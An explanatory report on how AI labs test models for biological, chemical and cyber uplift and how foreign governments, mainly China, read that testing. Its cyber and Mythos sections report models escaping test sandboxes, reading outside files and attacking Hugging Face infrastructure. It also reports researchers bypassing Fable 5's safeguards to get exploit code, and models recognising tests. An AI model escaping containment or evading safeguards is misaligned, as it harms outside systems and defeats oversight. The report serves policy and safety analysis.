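# How dangerous-capability evaluations by AI labs can be made legible as defensive

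## What do AI labs do when they test a model for dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, which in this report means harm through a biological, chemical or cyber attack. AI labs, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests before release, mostly by choice. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Under such a framework, a company describes in advance a level of ability that would worry it, tests each new model, and adds protections if the model reaches that level or if the tests cannot rule out that it does. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help novices develop a biological weapon.

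Labs try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, uses public tools such as a search engine as the baseline. A model gives no uplift by reciting a textbook chapter on toxins, because people could already read the textbook, but it might give a lot by catching the mistake in a novice's plan.

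A model's first answer is a poor guide to what it can do, so testers try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical example. Meta's testers tried a range of opening instructions, allowed very long answers, supplied tools when a task needed them, and reported the highest performance they saw in each area. They gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task and counted a single success as a pass, since a real attacker can also try again. They did not retrain the model for malicious use, which is a strong technique, because they assumed the attacker would not be an expert in building language models.

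Refusals are the main obstacle to elicitation. Developers train public models to decline harmful requests and often add classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but not what the model knows. Safeguards can also fail, because users find phrasings that get past them and a thief who copied the model could remove them. Labs therefore keep a version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", for testing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered scores in several biological tests, so Anthropic took some of its reported figures from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though that snapshot also refused occasionally.

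### A biological evaluation, step by step

Labs start with a threat scenario, because "could it help with a weapon?" is too vague to test. Anthropic uses two. In CB-1, a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, tries to make and use a known biological or chemical weapon with catastrophic potential. In CB-2, a well-resourced team wants a novel weapon, and the question is whether the model could replace the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The tests for the two differ a lot because a novice needs instruction, while the team already has competent people and lacks judgment that few people have.

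Labs next ask the model knowledge questions, because these are cheap and easy to repeat. One common set, the Virology Capabilities Test from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, covers troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists score about 22% on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download, a score of 52% on the text-only part, against 21% for experts. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong one. On a companion test about human pathogens of biosecurity concern, Beam scored 61%, and all 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert score of 31%.

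A model that can answer questions may still be unable to complete a job, so labs also set tasks for agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. Some of these tasks involve designing genetic sequences. Others test whether an agent could get an order past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous requests. Nobody orders any DNA; software or other models grade the design. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the screening task, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to drop that test because a design that earns full marks may still not work biologically.

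Reflection AI also ran a refusal test, which measures a model's safeguards rather than its capabilities. Beam refused 65% of 398 high-risk requests and answered 97% of 144 harmless ones.

When a test involves biological material, or comes close to it, labs can use a harmless stand-in that demands similar skills. For example, Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics tested whether Mythos 5.1 could predict the properties of the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists use as a delivery vehicle. Meta keeps private question sets on work that applies to harmful agents or to deliberate proxies for them. With a stand-in, the lab doesn't have to hold the pathogen, but someone has to argue that a model that succeeds with the stand-in would also succeed with the pathogen.

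Experts then red-team the model, which means they attack it on the lab's behalf to find what an enemy would find. Anthropic brought in specialists in chemical and biological defense, virology and biosecurity, who mostly used a helpful-only snapshot, web search and research tools to develop catastrophic scenarios. Each expert rated the outcome for uplift, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insight that few people in the world could offer), and for feasibility, from 0 to 3. The biologists' median uplift rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time, and no expert gave it a 4. The biologists rated the scenarios largely feasible.

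In one exercise, Anthropic set a defensive task. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell the generalists' work from that of the teams with plant-disease specialists. This result bears directly on whether a model can replace scarce expertise, and the exercise did not require anyone to plan an attack. It is less certain how far the result applies to weapons.

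### Trials with human participants

Experts can judge a plan, but they are poor substitutes for confused beginners, so a lab also needs to run trials with actual beginners. The two trials below show how much a trial's design affects what the lab learns.

Reflection AI recruited 20 people without science degrees to test a pre-launch version of its model Beam. Ten used Beam, and the other ten used Kimi K3, a rival model already available for download. Each person had five hours and only their assigned model to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus that scientists had already rebuilt and described. The test involved no laboratory work, and a specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted indicators. Nemesys Insights had deliberately left several key items out of the indicators so that the grading sheet could not serve as instructions.

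The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user, with 56 points, earned about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but acknowledges that the sample is tiny and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. No group had internet access only, so the trial compares a new model with an old one and cannot measure uplift in the usual sense. The scores suggest that most people of this kind make no progress in five hours. But a biosecurity official would worry about the single high scorer, and ten people per group are too few to show how rare such a person is.

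*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, which Active Site, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups were given five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless adeno-associated virus as the stand-in. Participants received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced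 them.

Only four people with AI access (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. In cell culture, the easiest of the three, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. That gap fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the fact and estimate a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

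So few participants finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so it does not show that the models were useless. It does make very large effects in mid-2025 unlikely, at least for novices like these. Experts and practiced forecasters had expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that respondents' estimates of biological risk drew closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts.

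In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report a quite different result from the Active Site trial. They gave novices up to 13 hours on computer-based biology problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The assisted novices beat the experts on three of the four test sets with an expert baseline. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered performance. Part of the gap between the two studies must come from the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

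### The decision on safeguards

After testing, companies weigh the results by different rules. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to determine with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the CB-1 threshold. It treats the model as if it does, and applies real-time classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, and security against theft. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only an expert would catch, but it still added the stricter biology safeguards. When it launched an earlier model, Fable 5, Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries.

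Reflection AI instead assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk Beam adds when comparable models are already free to download. On that basis, it rated the biological risk "Limited" and released the weights. Both approaches are defensible, but a reassuring result means something different under each, because only Reflection AI's depends on what competing models can already do.

### How chemical and cyber tests differ

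Chemical testing uses the same kinds of tools but is usually less extensive. Reflection AI's own chemical test of Beam was a single public set of 408 multiple-choice questions, supplemented by an outside assessment. Beam scored 62% on the questions, and guessing would give 25%. Anthropic relied on three chemistry experts, two of whom rated Mythos 5.1 level with a knowledgeable specialist while the third gave it a zero. That is very little evidence for a judgment. Amazon's study offers more data and suggests that high expert ratings don't necessarily indicate danger. Graders found expert-level instruction in 69% of the chemical plans they assessed and 19% of the biological ones, but the study confirmed no material uplift in either field.

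Cyber tests have much less need for a stand-in, because the model can carry out the attack itself. Meta used 40 "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of text, along with ten practice machines and 12 tasks that required a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Its rather small model solved ten puzzles and one exploit task, and took over none of the machines. The strongest models can do far more. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI (2026)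 then released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the level. Cyber tests are also harder to contain than written biology tests. While an outside partner was testing Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in its isolated test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

### Do the tests measure the risk?

Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biorisk evaluations of eight labs for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, and were not convinced that they measure the risk (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Models already outscored experts on most public question sets. Ho and Berg argued that a low score is good evidence of low risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out much of the real task. The private tests were worse documented. In one Anthropic trial, the alarm threshold was five times the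 internet-only baseline of 25%, which would put it at 125% of an unstated maximum. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects dangerous details, but thought it could not explain such omissions. They added that labs have an incentive to test too gently. None of the tests covered manual skill, and they barely covered access to a laboratory. Even so, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision that spring to add protections to Claude Opus 4, since the tests could not rule out the danger either.

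The Active Site trial is the kind of study they were calling for, and it answers part of the complaint about manual skill. It did not test whether participants could get hold of a laboratory, because they were given a fully equipped one. The models it tested are also now more than a year old. METR (2026), an evaluation group, published reflections by one of the trial's co-authors, who puts the cost at $1.9 million and notes that four frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year alongside the quicker tests. Question sets used to give a clear "no" when models scored below experts, but they no longer can.

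The labs' conclusions have also changed. In mid-2025, labs typically found that they could not rule out their models helping novices. By June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Bengio and colleagues report a problem with the tests that Ho and Berg did not dwell on: models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

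### Where the tests resemble weapons work

Someone who found the working papers of such an evaluation without context could easily misread them. In the Amazon study, the clearest example, 527 non-experts each received a target, a weapon type, a budget and a page on the life and radicalization of an invented attacker whose point of view they were to adopt. Participants planned the whole attack, from buying materials to avoiding capture. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the aim was at least 100 casualties. Nobody can learn whether a model helps novices plan attacks without having novices plan some, but the resulting files would contain hundreds of attack plans.

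The graders' backgrounds would not reassure a suspicious reader, because a weapons program would want to hire many of the same people. Technical experts could qualify for the Amazon panel through experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the operational experts included people with long careers in military, intelligence or police work on terrorism. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers came from chemical and biological defense.

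Secrecy also makes these tests resemble offensive work. Labs withhold questions, grading sheets and transcripts because publishing them could teach an attacker, and because a test is worthless if the model saw the questions in training. Outsiders can see that the material is withheld, but not why.

The hardest part of this testing to explain as defensive is elicitation, in which testers search for the most harmful thing a model can do and count it as a failure if they stop too soon. Anthropic had some of its own science fellows try to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible. In Amazon's study, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological field. Amazon then trained the model against requests in that field, updated its content filter and repeated the test until the uplift fell below the threshold. A weapons developer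 would have built on the same finding. Outsiders know that Amazon reduced the uplift instead because it published an account of what it did.

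## Has any government read American AI models and their testing as weapons development?

China's government has come close to reading them this way. Its Foreign Ministry has protested against reported American plans to probe Chinese networks with AI, and its minister of state security has named two American models as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Other officials, speaking anonymously, reportedly see one of those models as a potential offensive weapon. But no one in these statements accuses an AI lab of using safety tests as cover for weapons work.

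### China's protest of March 2026

In early March 2026, a Shenzhen TV reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about talks between the Pentagon and leading AI companies. According to press reports, the Pentagon wanted AI tools that would automatically search China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks for flaws to exploit in a conflict. Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the United States had been attacking Chinese infrastructure, and securing access to it for later use, since before AI was developed. Mao also objected that Washington "asks major tech companies to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". The ministry published the full exchange as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

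Mao was answering a question about a press report and named no company, model or test. The remark about technology companies is probably the most troublesome for AI labs, because if Beijing believes Washington can direct a lab, it won't be much reassured by the lab's sincerity about its own purposes.

### Claude Mythos, from April to September 2026

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's collection of Chinese reactions, recounts the main claims that the model had found and patched a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a media library, without help, and that it had broken out of a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. Anthropic also said that some of these skills came from general improvements rather than deliberate training. If so, nobody had set out to build a hacking tool,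 but outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access for defensive security work. Later that month, Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations had access and that Anthropic had named only 12. One of Axios's sources said the unnamed ones included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic spying agency. Anyone in Beijing judging the program by its named members would therefore have missed most of the participants, reportedly including the NSA.

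Chinese organizations were not given access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and that the company immediately refused. The request may or may not have had official backing. Li (2026), in *AI’s Mythos Moment Arrives*, called the arrangement "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to keep technological leadership through monopoly. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, so the essay carries more weight than ordinary commentary, but it is not government policy.

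On June 9, Anthropic released two newer versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter cited national security but gave no specific details.

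Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on June 30.

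In June, a test of safeguards prompted Washington to restrict foreign access to Anthropic models through an export control, and the government largely kept its reasons to itself. The order was more limited than accounts of a "Mythos" cutoff suggest. It lasted 18 days, did not cover April's Mythos Preview, and changed little in China, where Claude was already officially unavailable. It applied to allies as well as rivals. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Even so, an analyst in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the US government regards such models as strategic goods.

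Chinese industry concluded that China needs its own Mythos. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not afford to leave in American hands alone, according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*. Zhou had a commercial interest in that argument. At a conference on June 24, Zhou presented 360's own flaw-finding system as China's version of Mythos and said it had found 3,432 flaws, as Yuan (2026) reported in *周鸿祎：网络安全面临第二次“单向透明”，中国必须拥有自己的Mythos*. Regulators had confirmed 105 of them, about 3%. People in the industry had already used a similar nuclear label by April, according to China Electronics News (2026), whose article described Anthropic's limited release as putting defense first.

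In August, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive cyber weapon. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* and Now Finance's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器* both retell the report. According to Now Finance, the officials also worried about other advanced models and questioned why Anthropic denied China access even for ordinary purposes. Beijing planned no immediate action but was preparing responses, including sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies.

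This is the closest the record comes to a "yes", but it calls for caution. The report is anonymous, and it appeared weeks before a planned meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, when officials on any side may brief reporters for effect. The officials also reportedly feared how the model could be used, which is different from believing that Anthropic had built it as a weapon.

An on-record statement followed in September, when Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an article in the journal of the country's internet regulator. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, describes it as a rare official article. The Chinese text appears in Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Chen opens by calling AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry between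 great powers.

Chen lists six dangers and names Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen writes that some countries and organizations can now rapidly find flaws, link them into attack paths and complete complex hacks, and that this poses serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen does not allege that anyone has used either model against China. Chen also does not mention China's own offensive hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

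### How military and intelligence ties weaken a lab's case

A lab can sincerely say that it tests models to protect people while its government uses those models for something else. The Financial Times reported in June that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations and that the company had placed about half a dozen engineers there to adapt the model and support its use. Mythos could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, though it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives a milder account, in which the agency first examined its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and had only begun to explore offensive uses. A Chinese defense planner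 would probably still prepare for the offensive use that the Financial Times described.

After Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract ended, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Much of the labs' military work may be routine. CPO Magazine reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the military used Claude to summarize information for analysts and plan logistics. The magazine also mentions anonymous reports that the military used Claude during the attacks in Iran.

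The US government is also involved in the testing. When the June order ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the government's evaluators and computing power for the government's research. There is a good defensive reason for this, since outside testers can catch what a company misses. To a foreign observer, however, the US government gets an early look at what a new model can attack and how its safeguards work. The center that tested Fable 5's safeguards belongs to the Commerce Department and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon, but a foreign observer cannot know whether the two share findings.

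Anthropic has also blurred the meaning of "safeguard". In June, it told Fortune (2026) that some restrictions on Claude protect the lead that the United States and its allies hold in advanced chips, for example by keeping the model from optimizing adversaries' chips. That may be sound policy from an American point of view, but it gives a Chinese reader who knows about it less reason to see the company's other safeguards as protection for everyone.

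The company's politics add to the difficulty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants advanced chips kept out of China and has called the country's ruling party "the most capable threat" among authoritarian governments. In September, he published an essay calling for slower AI development and for further American limits on China's. China's Foreign Ministry called the warnings about China "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *China and the US are competing for AI dominance* (2026). Some people in China call Claude the "anti-China AI", although programmers there like its coding tool.

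Anthropic has responded mainly by setting limits on military use. Axios reported that the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes", while the company insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and the development of autonomous weapons. In February, the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off and to make its own suppliers do the same, and it labeled the company a "supply chain risk". The dispute is decent evidence that Anthropic is not simply an arm of the state, because a company that only wanted to please the military would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. But neither exclusion, as reported, would stop the NSA from using Claude to break into a Chinese power grid, the kind of operation Mao protested in March.

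Anthropic also points to Glasswing's defensive purpose, which fits Axios's reporting that most organizations with access in April were scanning their own systems. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model, and both Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment. In its June statement, Anthropic argued that government power to block releases should rest on a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. That position might help more, because outsiders could at least read the rules of such a process.

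### Do officials fear the model, its use by the state, or the tests?

The best-documented fear is of the model itself. Chen wrote about what Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber can do. On September 1, Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, similarly warned that some advanced models are now so good at finding flaws that they greatly lower the barrier to cyberattacks (Sun, 2026, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*). A person can have this fear without believing that America means harm, because a criminal with the same model would be dangerous too. Western governments share it. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned that advanced models could reshape hacking within months.

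In the March protest, Beijing also expressed fear of what the US government might do with the models. The reports about the NSA lend this fear some support, but they rely on anonymous sources and do not establish that anyone has attacked China with Mythos. A lab can do little to ease this fear by publishing more about its evaluations, because even a perfectly documented test would not show what an intelligence agency does with the finished model.

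There is much less evidence that officials fear the testing. Wang discussed it after several technology companies had recently disclosed that their models escaped test environments during safety evaluations and attacked real outside systems. He treated these break-ins as a warning about extreme loss of control, roughly as many Western safety researchers would. He did not describe them as attacks by the companies or their government, though he could easily have done so.

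Wang also accused certain countries, without naming them, of concocting false test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. The accusation is of dishonesty rather than weapons development, but it means that a Chinese regulator already regards some foreign evaluations as propaganda. A lab that publishes reassuring results about itself should not expect that regulator to accept them on trust.

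The tests also add to fear of the model. Much of what Chen knows about Mythos presumably comes from Anthropic, which announced the model's abilities and said they were too dangerous to release. Safety researchers read such an announcement as a warning, but a foreign intelligence service might see it more as the specifications of a weapon that only the other side is allowed to own.

Biological and chemical evaluations do not appear in these complaints. Chen's six dangers, as Martin describes them, concern political security, hacking, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls, automated decisions in public administration, and military operations. Wang raised biology only to warn that AI makes the field easier to enter and could lead to breaches of research ethics. Sun Chenghao, a scholar of international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, named biological misuse as a risk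 on which the two governments could cooperate. The Chinese accusations on record are about hacking, so a charge that American labs pursue biological or chemical weapons through their evaluations is, for now, something to anticipate. All of this evidence is Chinese, so it does not show what Russia or any other government may have alleged.

### Chinese defenders of restraint, and Chinese tests

Not everyone in China took the limited release of Mythos as a hostile act. ChinaTalk reports that a pseudonymous author defended it in GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, arguing that disclosing the threat would prompt people to build defenses, while releasing the ability itself could set off a catastrophe. The author admitted that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was right. A cybersecurity researcher using the name Wen'an thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems before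 anyone else got the model.

The state-run Global Times was also fairly measured. Ma reported there, in *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, that industry experts saw the model's skill as a double-edged sword. The experts also gave a civilian motive, saying that Anthropic needed a way to check the enormous amount of code its models write.

Skeptics more often suspected greed than aggression. Founder Park, a GeekPark subsidiary for entrepreneurs, compared the arrangement to collecting protection money. Another commentator saw both genuine concern about safety and a show of pricing power in the limited release.

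China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC had a more serious objection. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. Glasswing members could learn of the flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies had to search for them on their own and stayed exposed longer. This objection holds even if Anthropic's motives are entirely good, and only changing who is told about the flaws would resolve it.

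Chinese developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which tested models for seven kinds of danger, including cyberattack and biological and chemical risk. It used a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line. American labs were reaching much the same conclusion about their own models that summer. The Chinese government would therefore find it awkward to call such testing inherently weapons work. It also has experts who understand why a lab would ask a model dangerous questions.

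Earlier in 2026, though, Martin's news organization reported on leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed training platform. Its users rehearse cyberattacks on neighboring countries' critical infrastructure and may be training AI to support them. Officials who know of such a program at home could easily imagine that American "evaluations" conceal a similar one.

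## Why is defensive work hard to tell from offensive work, and what makes a signal credible?

A Chinese official can fear American models without believing that any American lab means harm. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's protective steps look threatening to another and prompt it to arm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, observes that people can bar their windows without endangering others, but states seldom have such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but a navy that strong could also threaten German trade and colonies, so German planners had to prepare for that threat whatever the British intended.

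Jervis used two variables to explain why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. The first is whether attack or defense has the advantage. A rough test is whether it takes more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar a rival spends on forces for attacking. The second is whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. A fort cannot move into another country, so it usually worries the neighbors less than a tank does. Together, the two variables yield four cases.

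| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The two postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and everyone is tempted to strike first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. States can make themselves safe while threatening others only a little. |
| **The two postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get some warning of an attack. | Doubly stable. |

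Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous case. Its leaders thought that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between preparing to defend and preparing to invade, so they hurried to move first. Trench warfare showed that they were wrong about the advantage, but only after their beliefs had helped cause the war.

In Jervis's essay, the closest parallel to a dangerous-capability evaluation is research on hunting submarines. Missile submarines suited a state that wanted only to retaliate, so a peaceful state could reassure its rival by giving up the research needed to find them. But Jervis noted that a state that does no such research cannot know what its rival might do to the state's own submarines. AI labs have much the same problem, because a lab that never tries to make its model attack a network will not know what a criminal or a foreign intelligence service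 could do with a similar model.

### Where the three kinds of testing fall

Bansak (2011) argues in *Toward a culture and regime of transparency* that biological weapons are doubly dangerous because offense has the advantage and is hard to tell from defense. Defenders must prepare for a wide range of agents, while an attacker needs only one, and both rely on the same science. Biodefense is meant to shift the balance toward defense, but rivals may see it as cover for a weapons program. "Advantage" is used more loosely here than in Jervis's work, since biological weapons cannot occupy territory.

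Since 1915, 44 countries have been suspected of pursuing biological weapons, and 18 of them probably never had a program, according to a study summarized in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues. Nathan Paxton, one of the contributors, points out that ambiguity about a program's purpose may shrink as it moves from basic research toward a weapon. A biological evaluation of an AI model takes place at the very start of that path, where observers have the least evidence, and it often consists only of questions and answers, with no laboratory to inspect.

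Chemical testing is just as ambiguous at the design stage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI built for drug discovery was repurposed and generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of them not on any regulatory watchlist. It treats this kind of design ability as a greater worry than access to information. Defensive and offensive work probably look less alike at later stages. An army that wants to use a chemical weapon needs it in bulk, along with munitions, and its opponents can issue masks and suits. So a chemical evaluation starts in the doubly dangerous case, but a real weapons program would have to leave it, and would become easier to recognize as it did.

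Cyber tests are the hardest to classify as defensive or offensive, because the balance between attack and defense depends on who learns of a flaw first. IDC analysts raised this objection to Project Glasswing. A defensive test can also look like an attack. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For Hugging Face, this was a break-in. People can describe it as a test that went wrong largely because OpenAI disclosed it to the public and to European regulators.

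### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Inspections largely solve this problem for nuclear power. Reactor fuel and bomb material are hard to tell apart, but states let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants because the plants reveal little about the rest of their economy or armed forces. Tristan Volpe, another contributor to the Bertherat collection, attributes this to nuclear power's low "integration", his and Jane Vaynman's term for how deeply a technology is built into both civilian and military life. When a technology is highly integrated and its peaceful and military uses look alike, inspectors need to see a great deal, and the host has a lot to lose by showing them. Volpe calls this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and he places biotechnology, cyber capabilities and the large general-purpose models behind today's AI in it.

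A lab can be reluctant to admit inspectors for innocent reasons. An inspector who checks the purpose of a hacking test might also learn how the lab trains its models, or which unpatched flaws it has found in other people's software.

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) follows a model's development from data and computing power to deployment and finds ambiguity at every stage. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, thinks a model's general abilities are especially hard to classify, because a system trained to help with medical diagnosis could also sort casualties on a battlefield. Deployment offers more clues about purpose, such as which partners a company chooses and what its policies let them do. Since an evaluation measures abilities, a foreign analyst may learn less about a lab's purpose from its evaluation results than from its contracts.

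### What makes a signal costly

If observers can't tell a lab's purpose from the work itself, they have to infer it from how the lab behaves. Governments have long reasoned this way. In 1906, Britain dismissed a Russian protest about British activities in a district of Persia, arguing that the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack India's frontier or put pressure on Britain. Britain was looking for behavior that a peaceful state would have no reason for. A lab trying to reassure people needs instead to act in ways that a hostile lab would avoid.

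*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies this idea to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if the sender backs down. To reassure others, the signal must also expose a hostile sender to a greater loss than a peaceful one, since otherwise both would send it. The report distinguishes four kinds of costly signal, taken from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021).

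A lab ties its hands when it makes a promise it would lose a lot by breaking. It could, for example, publicly promise never to give the results of its biological tests to a military or intelligence agency, and expect to lose customers and staff if it were caught doing so. But a lab can usually rewrite its own promises. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its core safety commitments in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. The company evidently decided it could bear the consequences of backing down. A contract with penalties would bind a lab more tightly if someone outside the lab could enforce it.

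Sunk costs are paid at the start, whatever happens later. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities, though a secret weapons program could easily afford such a facility and would probably want one. The system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April is another plausible example. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* notes that the card runs to 244 pages and describes a model that the company did not intend to release to the public. A secret weapons program would have little reason to describe its best tool at such length.

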